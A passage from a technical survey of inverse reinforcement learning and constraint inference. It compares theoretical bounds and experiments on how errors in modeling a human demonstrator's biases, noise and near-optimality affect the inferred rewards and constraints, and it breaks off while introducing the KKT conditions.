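Hong and colleagues apply their bound to two familiar biases. In the first, the demonstrator has false beliefs about the dynamics, such as thinking an icy path is safe, while the learner assumes the demonstrator knows the truth. In the second, the demonstrator is more short-sighted than the learner assumes. In both cases, the size of the learner's mistake about the demonstrator limits the error in the inferred reward.

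For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, explicit limits follow from how much the mistake can change an action's value. Suppose every reward lies between −R and R, and the mistake changes the values Q\* by at most Δ. An action's log-probability then changes by at most 2βΔ, because its own value may move by Δ while the values of the alternatives move by Δ in the opposite direction. The KL divergence is therefore at most 2βΔ, and the squared error in the reward is at most 4βΔ/c.

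For false beliefs, let D be the largest total difference between the believed and true next-state probabilities for any action. Then Δ is at most γRD/(1 − γ)², and

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ 4βγRD / (c(1 − γ)²).

If a demonstrator believes that every step will succeed but 30% of steps slip, D is 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the limit on Δ is 54R. All values lie between −10R and 10R, so no two can differ by more than 20R, and the limit adds nothing here. It becomes informative when D is below about 0.22.

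For myopia, let the two discount factors be γ₁ and γ₂. Then

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ 4βR |γ₁ − γ₂| / (c(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

The part that depends on the discount factors equals the difference between 1/(1 − γ₁) and 1/(1 − γ₂). The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to someone with discount factor γ, so an error of 0.01 in γ is much more serious for patient people:

| Demonstrator's γ | Learner's γ | Steps that matter to the demonstrator | Steps the learner assumes | Difference |
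|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.96 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.89 | 0.90 | 9.1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.989 | 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 | 909 |

If β, R and c stay the same, the limit on the squared error grows a thousandfold from the second row to the last, so the limit on the error itself grows about 32-fold.

Long horizons also magnify errors in estimating the demonstrator's policy from data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits the error in the recovered reward into an error in the estimated Q-values and an error in the estimated log-probabilities of actions. The log-probability error is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, and by coefficients that depend on how well the demonstrations cover the relevant states.

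### Experiments with simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues first tested their theory in three gridworlds where moves slipped 30% of the time. The simulated demonstrators were wrong about how often they would slip, or were more short-sighted than the learner assumed. The researchers varied the size of the bias and compared the error in the demonstrator model with the error in the inferred reward.

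The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a standard test environment in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. Some simulated players had wrong beliefs about how the craft moves. Others were still learning the game, so their mistakes didn't come from a single bias that a researcher could specify in advance.

Finally, they collected games from ten human players, trained a policy to imitate them, and blended that policy with a near-optimal one. By changing the proportions, they could vary the gap between the behavior and the learner's model.

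In these tests, the inferred rewards generally improved as the gap narrowed, as the linear bound predicts. The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) also suggest that the gap matters, because using the wrong model did much more harm than the demonstrators' biases alone did.

The experiments are good evidence that ordinary biases needn't behave like the adversarial one, but the test with people is weaker than it may look. It blends two policies, so the behavior changes gradually in one direction, from human-like to near-optimal. But the error in a real model of people could point in any direction, including one where the likelihood is nearly flat. The test also measures the model's error against an imitation of the players, which may differ from how they play.

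Researchers can also narrow the gap by training people to follow the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested this with ten people in each condition, who compared pairs of short recordings so that a learner could infer a reward from their preferences. One group learned to prefer the recording with the higher total reward (the "partial return" model), and another to prefer the one closer to optimal behavior (the "regret" model). Training in the regret model produced rewards that led to near-optimal performance more often than a control condition did, while training in the partial-return model led to comparatively poor performance. One possible explanation is that people's preferences can reveal little about the reward even when they follow a model closely, which in Hong and colleagues' terms would mean a small c.

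### When log-concavity fails

Skalse and Abate call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" and criticize Hong and colleagues for not establishing whether to expect it in typical problems. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They examine the condition only in examples, and it fails in one of them, a 3-by-3 grid.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) have since clarified part of the question for maximum causal entropy. The log-likelihood is always concave in the reward, and so has no separate peaks, if only the starting state is random, but it may not be concave if actions have random outcomes.

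In the counterexample, a person chooses between a path that always leads to square Y and one that leads to square X or square Y with equal probability. Each square offers one action with an unknown reward, θ_X or θ_Y, and another worth nothing. The learner sees a single trip, in which the person takes the uncertain path, arrives at Y and takes the action with the unknown reward. The negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better explanations, is 1.29 when (θ_X, θ_Y) is (2, 4) and 1.48 when it is (−4, 2). At the midpoint, (−1, 3), it is 1.64, which is higher than at either endpoint, so the log-likelihood is not concave.

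This is relevant to Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, where moves slip at random 30% of the time. But the problem arises from chance in the recordings, such as arriving at Y instead of X. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the effect of chance averages out with unlimited data if the learner has the right dynamics. The proof of Hong and colleagues' bound requires only that the average log-likelihood be strongly concave, so the counterexample doesn't refute the bound for unlimited data.

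For finite data, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyze a different objective, which is always convex. The learner picks the θ that minimizes

J\*(θ) − θ · φ̂,

where J\*(θ) is the highest achievable reward under θ, including the entropy bonus, and φ̂ is the average total of each feature in the recordings. With deterministic outcomes this is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood.

They also don't need a single c that holds everywhere, because they prove that the curvature can't change too quickly, a property called *pseudo-self-concordance*. In the two-route example with β = 1, the curvature changes by at most a factor of *e* for each unit of θ. If crossing is worth 1, the curvature there is 0.197, so it is at least 0.072 anywhere within one unit. The analysis can use 0.072 once there is enough data to place the estimate near the peak, even if the curve is almost flat farther away.

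They prove that the squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations, so a hundred times as much data reduces the error itself about tenfold. The theorem holds even if the demonstrator doesn't follow the model, but the error is then measured from the best-fitting reward, not the true one. For example, if the true value is 1, the model predicts that 73.1% of walkers cross. If 75% actually cross, more recordings bring the learner's estimate closer to 1.10 instead of 1.

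### Why both sets of theorems can be correct

Skalse and Abate's pessimistic theorems concern the worst case among all possible rewards, whereas Hong and colleagues' optimistic bound concerns the average model error at one true reward, with the limit R on rewards and the curvature c fixed in advance. If c is zero or R is unlimited, that bound is infinite and therefore compatible with every failure that Skalse and Abate describe.

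The two sides also measure errors in the reward differently. The STARC distance ignores the scale of rewards, while the distance between parameters depends heavily on it. The examples so far include cases where the two disagree completely:

| True reward | Inferred reward | Distance between parameters | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A is worth 0.01 more than route B | Route B is worth 0.01 more than route A | 0.02 | 1 |
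| Crossing is worth 10 more than going around | Crossing is worth 1,000 more | 990 | 0 |
| Walkers pay a deposit of 180 and get 200 back | There is no deposit | 269 | 1 |

In the first case, the inferred reward reverses the ranking of the routes even though its parameter error is tiny. Which measure is more useful depends on what is at stake. A small parameter error limits the absolute harm. If the feature totals of any policy have a size of at most B, a robot that optimizes the inferred reward loses at most 2B‖θ̂ − θ\*‖ compared with the best policy. But if routes A and B were the only options and 0.01 was the difference between a good outcome and a bad one, the reversed ranking would be what mattered.

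The deposit is the more worrying case because both distances are large. It is also the case that Hong and colleagues' assumptions exclude.

### Measuring performance instead of parameters

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measure how well a robot performs with the inferred reward, which avoids the choice between these distances. Their learner can request demonstrations in environments with different dynamics. It first tries each environment in turn, then selects those expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. For example, demonstrations by the same person on icy and dry ground can distinguish rewards that would look identical on ice alone.

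Their main theorems assume that the expert follows maximum causal entropy with a known β. An appendix extends the results to experts who act as though they had a slightly different reward. The robot's loss in any of the environments is then at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the robot collects demonstrations. The second is the expert's own loss in the environment where the expert does worst, and more data doesn't reduce it. With enough demonstrations, the robot therefore does about as well as the expert, apart from the constant. Performance here includes the entropy bonus, so an expert who is too careful or too random also counts as suboptimal.

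An error in β fits this framework because it only rescales the reward. The limit on the expert's loss is proportional to (β_E/β − 1)², where β_E is the expert's true value and β is the learner's, so halving the relative error in β reduces the limit to a quarter of its size. This is a larger improvement than Hong and colleagues promise for the same reduction in error.

The assumption is strict, though, because a single reward close to the true one must explain the expert's behavior in every environment. Demonstrators who satisfy it are similar to the class that Skalse and Abate found to be harmless, and many myopic people don't belong to that class. The myopic demonstrator in the gate example acts as though the gate were worth −0.25, which isn't close to its true value of 2, and the apparent value would change in an environment where the payoff came sooner.

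"Close" is also defined strictly. The distance between the two rewards, multiplied by βBH(H + 1), must be at most 1, where H is the number of steps in a trajectory and B now limits the size of the features at each step. With the settings in Villin and colleagues' experiments (β = 20, B = 1 and H = 100), the rewards must be within about 0.000005 of each other, although the true reward can have a size of up to 1. If the true reward has size 1 and the demonstrations can reveal all of its components, an error of 0.001% in β would be too large for the theorem to apply.

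## The view that learners should model the demonstrator's biases

If better demonstrator models give better inferences, an obvious improvement is to include the biases that psychologists have documented. Chan, Critch and Dragan argue for this in *Human irrationality*. More surprisingly, they also argue that a learner that knows a person's bias can infer more about what the person wants from their biased behavior than it could from perfectly rational behavior. Their learner infers rewards, not constraints.

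### Biases as changes to one equation

An optimal planner can calculate how good each state is with the *Bellman update*:

V_{i+1}(s) = max_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV_i(s′)].

The planner starts with a guess for the value V of every state, such as zero. For each action in a state, it adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of the next state s′, and averages this sum over the possible next states. The highest average becomes the state's new value. The planner repeats this for all states until the values stop changing.

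Chan and colleagues simulate each bias by changing one part of the update.

| Bias | Change to the update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | An average that strongly favors better actions replaces the maximum | With β = 0, all actions count equally |
| Illusion of control | Each probability is raised to the power n, then rescaled | With n = 2, a 30% chance of slipping feels like 16% |
| Optimism | Each probability is multiplied by exp(ω × the outcome's value), then rescaled | If slipping costs 2, a 30% chance feels like 5% with ω = 1 and like 76% with ω = −1 (pessimism) |
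| Loss aversion | Gains become log(1 + r) and losses become −c log(1 + \|r\|) | With c = 2, a gain of 3 counts as 1.4 and a loss of 3 as −2.8 |
| Myopia | γ is lower, or the planner stops after h updates | With h = 5, nothing more than five steps away matters |
| Hyperbolic discounting | r + V is divided by 1 + kV, and γ disappears | With k = 0.1 and no immediate reward, a future value of 10 counts as 5 |

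They also model people who judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment, which they call extremal bias.

### What a known bias can reveal

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states carried rewards with four possible values each, which gave 64 possible reward settings. Simulated people produced trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner knew each person's bias and its exact strength, and used Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each setting. Chan and colleagues scored it by *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability it gave to the true setting, so lower is better. A learner that gave all 64 settings equal probability would score 4.16.

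With enough data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner did better than it did with a rational person. For 30-step trajectories, the learner did best with optimism at ω = 3.16, followed by illusion of control at n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise at β = 10. An n below 1 is the opposite of an illusion of control. With n = 0.1, a 30% chance of slipping feels like 48%, so the person believes they have little influence over what happens. These strengths were the best of many, and extreme strengths often made inference worse, so the result doesn't show that biased people are generally easier to understand.

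Biases can help a learner infer the reward because rational behavior is often the same for many different rewards. If crossing the courtyard is better than going around, a perfect optimizer always crosses, whether the advantage is 1 or 2. With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, 73% of walkers cross when the advantage is 1 and 88% when it is 2, so enough recordings will distinguish the two rewards. The difference would matter to a robot that later had to decide whether to cross despite a penalty of 1.5. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems rational behavior reveals nothing about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behavior identifies it exactly. The proof assumes that the learner knows the probability of every action, which would take unlimited recordings.

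They found similar results on a 5-by-5 grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards. In one example, a rational person always detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the other reward is 1 or 0. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the other reward if it is 1 but not if it is 0, so their behavior reveals its value.

The last test simulated a car merging between two slower cars. The driver had one of four possible settings for how much it cared about keeping to a target speed, so a learner that assigned them equal probability would have a log loss of 1.386.

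| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward weights (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

All four drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved alike, so the learner found out almost nothing from them. Among the drivers who planned fewer steps ahead, those who cared most about speed drove off the road to overtake. This was poor driving, but it was very informative to the learner. The similarity scores come from a second method that started its search at the true weights, which a real learner couldn't do.

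### The cost of ignoring a bias

Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, whatever the person's actual bias. This wrong model harmed inference more than the biases themselves did. It could even make the inference worse than the prior, in which case the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations.

The myopic demonstrator in the gate example shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner considers it equally likely that the gate's delayed reward is 3, the correct value, or 0. After seeing the demonstrator take the colonnade once, a learner that assumes the demonstrator is patient lowers the probability of the correct value from 50% to 5%. A learner that assumes the right discount factor leaves it at about 50%, because a myopic person would probably take the colonnade in either case.

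Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it doesn't measure how much a robot would lose by acting on them. The comparison also puts the Boltzmann model at a disadvantage, because the learner could not adjust β to fit the person.

Chan and colleagues' most useful result for designers is that even an approximate model of the bias can help. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that confused the two forms of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, also did better than the Boltzmann learner. However, a learner needs a precise model to benefit from the extra information in biased behavior.

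### Fitting beta to the person

A simpler approach is to keep the Boltzmann model and adjust β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, added a calibration phase in which a person pursues rewards that the learner already knows. The learner finds the β that makes the person's choices most likely, then uses that β to infer an unknown reward.

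They simulated people on a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colors, each worth a different amount. Calibration used five demonstrations for each of four known rewards, and the learner then inferred a new reward from five more. Regret was 0 if the learner did as well as it would have with the true reward and 1 if it did no better than moving at random. For people with both myopia and extremal bias, the average regret was 0.37 when the learner assumed β = 1, 0.11 when it fitted β, and 0.05 when it had an exact model of both biases. The last two figures are too uncertain to show a real difference.

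Fitting β didn't help with optimism. The best β for an optimist varied widely from one reward to another, so a β calibrated on one task was a poor guide to the best β for another. When the optimism was strong, the Boltzmann model couldn't fit the behavior well with any reward. For myopic people, the best β varied much less, but the method still failed when the myopia was extreme. At γ = 0.1, the model fitted the behavior well with almost any reward, so the learner couldn't tell which was correct.

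Ghosal and colleagues recommend choosing a low β when there is no good estimate. If a person's choice is worse than the best one by Δ, the learner gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βΔ) under the true reward. For Δ = 1, this bound is 37% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5, so with a high β a single mistake can lead the learner to almost rule out the true reward. The advice is not safe for constraint inference, because too low a β can make the learner miss real constraints and infer false ones.

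A small study with seven people supported fitting β. The participants gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of trajectories, which was easier. Fitting β gave better results than setting β = 1 for the demonstrations, but made little difference for the comparisons, where people made few mistakes. The method relies on people pursuing the reward they are given during calibration.

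One β per person may still be too coarse. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β vary from state to state. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set it separately for each judgment people make when they compare a language model's answers. A second language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner uses

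β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β changes around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice that is 90% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.018, and one that is 10% likely to be biased gets 0.98. Horter and colleagues trained on data in which the biased answer won three comparisons out of four. Their model chose unbiased answers more often than models trained without the adjustment. But they simulated the biased judgments, and they needed examples with known correct answers to choose k and θ. A low β also only makes the learner ignore a biased choice. It doesn't tell the learner what the person would have chosen without the bias.

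### Why behavior and simplicity are not enough

Calibration and hand-built bias models both require knowledge that doesn't come from the demonstrations being interpreted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such knowledge is unavoidable. They describe a person as a combination of a reward and a *planner*, a function that turns the reward into behavior and contains all the person's biases. Suppose a walker goes around the courtyard every day. At least three combinations explain this perfectly:

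| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always chooses the best route | Going around is better |
| Always chooses the worst route | Crossing is better |
| Always goes around, whatever the reward | Both routes are equally good |

The general proof is that for any behavior, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because such a planner can specify what the person does in all of them.

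Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that this preference doesn't solve the problem:

1. Anyone who has the planner and the reward can calculate the behavior from them. A program for both therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone.
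2. Explanations like the three in the table need only the program for the behavior and a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest possible.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines. The opposite of the person's true reward is therefore part of an explanation about as simple as the correct one.

The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is more complex than the simplest ones. They point out that it would have to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. The third step doesn't depend on this conjecture, and the problem it identifies is serious enough by itself, since a learner that prefers simple explanations couldn't tell whether a person was pursuing a goal or trying to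 avoid it.

Their poker example is more realistic. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one possible hand of Bob's would beat, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and, judging by the cards, expect to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose. These goals are opposites. Watching Alice play a hand in which she could see Bob's cards would help to show which goal she has, but only if one assumes that she is trying to achieve it.

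Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as reasonable behavior. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), when people compare options without giving them full attention, a learner that only collects their answers passively can't determine how inattention distorts them, even with unlimited comparisons. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still learning and is assumed only to have *no regret*, meaning that their average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks toward zero. In general, a learner can infer only which action this demonstrator prefers in each state. Assuming Boltzmann rationality makes it possible to bound the error in the inferred reward, but the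 paper notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to know the exact value of every action.

### Learning the bias from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data using two such assumptions. Both of their methods assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. The first also requires some tasks with known rewards. It trains a neural network to reproduce the person's planning on those tasks, then uses the network to infer rewards on other tasks. The second also assumes that people are close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

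They tested the methods on 14-by-14 grids with twelve kinds of simulated demonstrators. The first six were an optimal planner and five biased planners: a myopic one, two kinds of hyperbolic discounters, and two that were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise. They scored each method by the reward a robot earned when it acted on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

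| The learner's model of the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumed near-optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Neural network, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Neural network, learned with some known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Neural network, learned from near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |

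Shah, Gundotra and colleagues conclude that learning a bias helps somewhat, but much less than using a neural network instead of an exact planner hurts. They base this on the results for the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner scored 98.1% and the two learned planners scored 86.9% and 86.2%. The exact planner also beat the learned ones on every biased demonstrator without noise, even though its assumptions were slightly wrong. But it did very badly with several noisy demonstrators, and scored only 9% with the one whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise. Overall, across the twelve demonstrators, both learned planners did better. A neural network clearly introduces errors of its own, but these results are a weaker objection to learning biases than the paper's conclusion suggests.

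The experiments also show Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained the second method without first making the planner optimal, it was almost useless for finding out what the demonstrator wanted, and its average score fell from 86% to 3%. Yet this version predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner.

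The most practical way around the problem is to use tasks with known rewards, and researchers who infer constraints may already have data from some. Scobee and Sastry, for example, had recordings of walks without the obstacle. Designers who know the reward could use such recordings to measure bias, provided people have the same biases when constraints apply. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues warn that biases probably differ between tasks because people use different rules of thumb for each.

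### How real people differ from the Boltzmann model

Most of these tests used simulated people, so they don't show which biases matter most in practice. Experiments with real people have found at least two ways the Boltzmann model fails even when the reward is simple.

People tend to treat similar options as one. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues asked online volunteers to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A second group of 37 people saw the same paths plus two equally short ones on the right, and 41% chose the left. The Boltzmann model treats every path as a separate option and predicts 23% for this group. Bobu and colleagues' model divides a path's weight by the number of similar paths and predicts 47.5%.

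A constraint learner that uses the Boltzmann model would overestimate how many people go right. If five people all went left, it would calculate a 0.07% probability of this happening by chance, when the true probability is about 1.2%. It would therefore infer too readily that the right side was closed.

Their model was not better in every test. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and the researchers inferred the reward repeatedly, each time using a different random sample of alternative movements. Their model usually gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model when they used one demonstration at a time, but the Boltzmann model was more consistent when they combined all twelve people's demonstrations.

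People also have habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. If the reward is known, the usual Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats every choice as independent. They instead assume that a person chooses a whole policy π and sticks to it, so past choices help to predict future ones. The probability of choosing π is proportional to exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward.

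Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare and deliver soup. The usual Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The new model was nearly as accurate as one trained to imitate other human players, although it needed no human data in advance and each game lasted less than three minutes. They argue that a model that can't explain behavior when the reward is known can't recover the right reward when it is unknown. They expect their model to improve reward inference but did not test this.

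Habits are a particular problem for Scobee and Sastry's method, which treats demonstrations as independent. In the courtyard example with β = 1, each walk around the edge multiplies the odds of a ban by 8.4, so twenty walks multiply them by about 3 × 10¹⁸. But if all twenty recordings show one person with a fixed habit, and the probability of adopting a route as a habit equals the probability of choosing it for a single walk, the recordings together should multiply the odds by only 8.4.

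### Modeling memory and attention

Some recent work models the limits that cause biases instead of the biases themselves. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains seemingly irrational behavior as the result of imperfect memory and infers a person's memory limits from their actions. It assumes that both the person and the learner know how the environment works, and acknowledges that its model of memory is probably too simple for real people.

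Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer what a driver fails to pay attention to. In their model, a driver plans using a simplified picture of the road with only some of its objects. Drivers are more likely to choose a picture that contains few objects and leads to good decisions, but they may also tend to notice or ignore certain things. For example, someone used to driving in southern California may ignore ice. A standard reward learner could wrongly infer that this driver doesn't mind the risk of sliding into a parked car.

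Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies and tried to recover each driver's tendencies from 125 trips. They recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones, which carried a penalty of 10 if hit, more successfully than a tendency to ignore parked cars, which carried a penalty of 100. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that most drivers in the model notice parked cars whatever their tendency, so their behavior is weak evidence of that tendency. These tests included only hazards, but a constraint learner would also need to detect options that people overlook, such as the cheaper pack of peanuts.

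## The view that learners should assume less about the demonstrator

Modeling people's biases requires knowing what the biases are. A learner can instead replace the full behavioral model with a weaker claim that is more likely to be true, such as "nobody takes more than 20% longer than necessary", and draw only the conclusions that follow from it. But without a probability for every trajectory, the learner can't rank all possible constraints, so it often has to leave part of the space undecided.

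### Demonstrators who are close to optimal

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) begin by assuming that the demonstrator optimizes perfectly. They give the learner the cost of every trajectory, the system's dynamics, and the start and end of each task. If a demonstration is the lowest-cost permitted trajectory, every lower-cost trajectory between the same two points must violate a constraint somewhere.

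The method first generates lower-cost trajectories by *hit-and-run sampling*. It starts from one such trajectory and repeatedly changes it by a random amount in a random direction, keeping the cost below the demonstration's. It then divides the space into cells and solves an integer program that gives each cell a value of 0 (permitted) or 1 (forbidden). The values must add up to 0 along each demonstration and to at least 1 along each lower-cost trajectory.

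Many solutions usually satisfy these conditions, including "forbid everything unseen". To find which cells must be forbidden, the learner provisionally sets each cell to 0 and checks whether any solution remains. If none does, and the assumptions hold, the cell is forbidden. The other unvisited cells stay undecided unless the designers add a preference, such as one for smooth shapes.

A 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area initially had 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden squares. Four demonstrations reduced this number to 256, and the lower-cost trajectories reduced it to three. No further task could have distinguished between those three, because no lower-cost trajectory would pass through only one of the two uncertain squares.

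Chou and colleagues also prove that if the system moves at most a distance Δ in one step, such a learner can't establish that anything deeper than Δ inside a forbidden region is forbidden. A trajectory that reaches the interior has to land in the outer layer first, so a ban on that layer alone would explain why no demonstrator took it. This doesn't matter for a robot with the same step limit, but one that can take longer steps could cross that layer in a single step and land in the unproven interior.

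Real demonstrators aren't perfect, so the method must allow for some error. Suppose a demonstration has cost c, which is at most a fraction δ above the cost of the best permitted trajectory. The best permitted cost is then at least c/(1 + δ), and only trajectories with a lower cost than that are certain to break a rule. In the courtyard example, walking around the edge takes 60 seconds and crossing takes 40. Suppose a third route, which cuts one corner, takes 55 seconds.

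| δ | Routes faster than this must break a rule | Cutting the corner (55 seconds) | Crossing (40 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 seconds | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 0.1 | 54.5 seconds | Undecided | Forbidden |
| 0.2 | 50 seconds | Undecided | Forbidden |
| 0.5 | 40 seconds | Undecided | Undecided |

It doesn't matter whether the slack comes from habit, impatience or overlooked routes, as long as their combined effect stays within the bound. Repetition is harmless too, because twenty identical walks provide no more evidence than one, whereas under Boltzmann rationality each repetition adds evidence.

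An error in δ is also easier to manage than an error in β. If δ is too large, the learner misses constraints but never infers false ones. If δ is too small, the learner may infer false constraints and will be certain of them. For example, suppose the courtyard is open but everyone goes around it out of habit, which takes 50% longer than crossing. A learner with δ = 0.2 will conclude from a single walk that crossing is forbidden.

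Comparing demonstrations of the same task provides a partial check on δ. If one walker takes 60 seconds and another takes 75, the slower one is at least 25% worse than optimal, so δ = 0.2 is too small. A learner that used it anyway would conclude from the 75-second walk that every route under 62.5 seconds is forbidden, including the one the other walker took. But the check can't detect a bias that all the demonstrators share.

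Chou and colleagues point out that a large δ may leave little to learn, and suggest assigning each trajectory in the gap a probability of being unsafe. They tried this with people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. If a demonstration had cost c, they treated any trajectory with a cost below 0.9c as certainly unsafe. Between 0.9c and c, the probability fell steadily from one to zero. This reintroduces a small noise model, with numbers they chose rather than estimated from the drivers. The error in the inferred constraint was the highest in any of their experiments.

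Bounds of this kind also work for inferring rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a declared limit on how suboptimal they are. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, so each new demonstrator can only shrink this set. They prove that the set can come close to the rewards under which the true expert is optimal, even if no demonstrator is near-optimal, provided the demonstrations cover enough different behavior.

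They also construct data on which their method's error can be made arbitrarily small, but a maximum-entropy estimator's error never falls below a fixed amount, even when it sets a separate β for each demonstrator from the declared limits. The guarantees require every declared limit to be true. If one is too tight, the learner can discard the correct reward.

### Better trajectories and distance from the data

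If a trajectory scores better on the task objective than the demonstration, at least one of its steps must be forbidden, but the learner can't tell which. Chou and colleagues narrow down the possibilities by changing only a short part of a demonstration at a time. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, use distance instead, which lets them train a neural network without a mathematical model of the environment.

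They assume that every demonstration earns at least 1 − δ times the best permitted reward. Their learner trains a policy to earn as much as possible under the constraint it has inferred so far, and then does the following:

1. It keeps a trajectory only if 1 − δ times its reward is at least the reward of the demonstration from the same starting point.
2. It treats the demonstrated states as permitted and the states on the kept trajectories as unlabeled.
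3. It marks an unlabeled state as forbidden if its distance from the nearest demonstrated states exceeds a threshold.
4. It trains a classifier on the permitted and forbidden states, updates the policy, and repeats.

The myopic demonstrator who earns 1 at the colonnade instead of 2 at the gate meets the assumption if δ is at least 0.5. With δ = 0.6, the first step discards trips through the gate, so the learner doesn't infer the false ban it inferred under Boltzmann rationality. But the formula makes sense only for positive rewards, and in Peng and Billard's reaching tasks the reward is minus the distance traveled. Taken literally, the first step would then keep trajectories slightly longer than the demonstration, even though a demonstrator's failure to take a longer path is no evidence of a rule.

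The distance threshold is a second assumption, unrelated to how demonstrators choose. Peng and Billard interpret it as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region. With a threshold of zero, the learner would forbid nearly every unlabeled state that the demonstrators hadn't visited. For the robot HalfCheetah, they set the threshold by assuming that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visits are forbidden, which requires knowing a lot about the constraint before inferring it.

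In one test, the method inferred a hidden speed limit from 30 demonstrations by a simulated robot arm. Policies trained with the inferred limit broke the real one on 3.47% of steps, compared with 28.1% for Anwar and colleagues' maximum-entropy method. In another test, the arm had to avoid tall cylinders. The method found 94% of the forbidden space from ten demonstrations, and the resulting policy entered forbidden space on fewer than 1% of steps. But only 47.6% of the space the method marked as forbidden was actually forbidden.

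### Demonstrators who can't improve by a small change

Both methods so far compare a demonstration with the best of all permitted trajectories. A weaker assumption is that the demonstrator couldn't have done better by changing the trajectory slightly. For instance, someone who always walks around the south side of a pond may not know about a shorter path on the north side, but still take the inside of every bend.

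The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions* express this mathematically. If x minimizes a cost f(x) subject to the limit g(x) ≤ 0, even just among nearby alternatives, then in ordinary cases there is a number λ, called a *multiplier*, such that:

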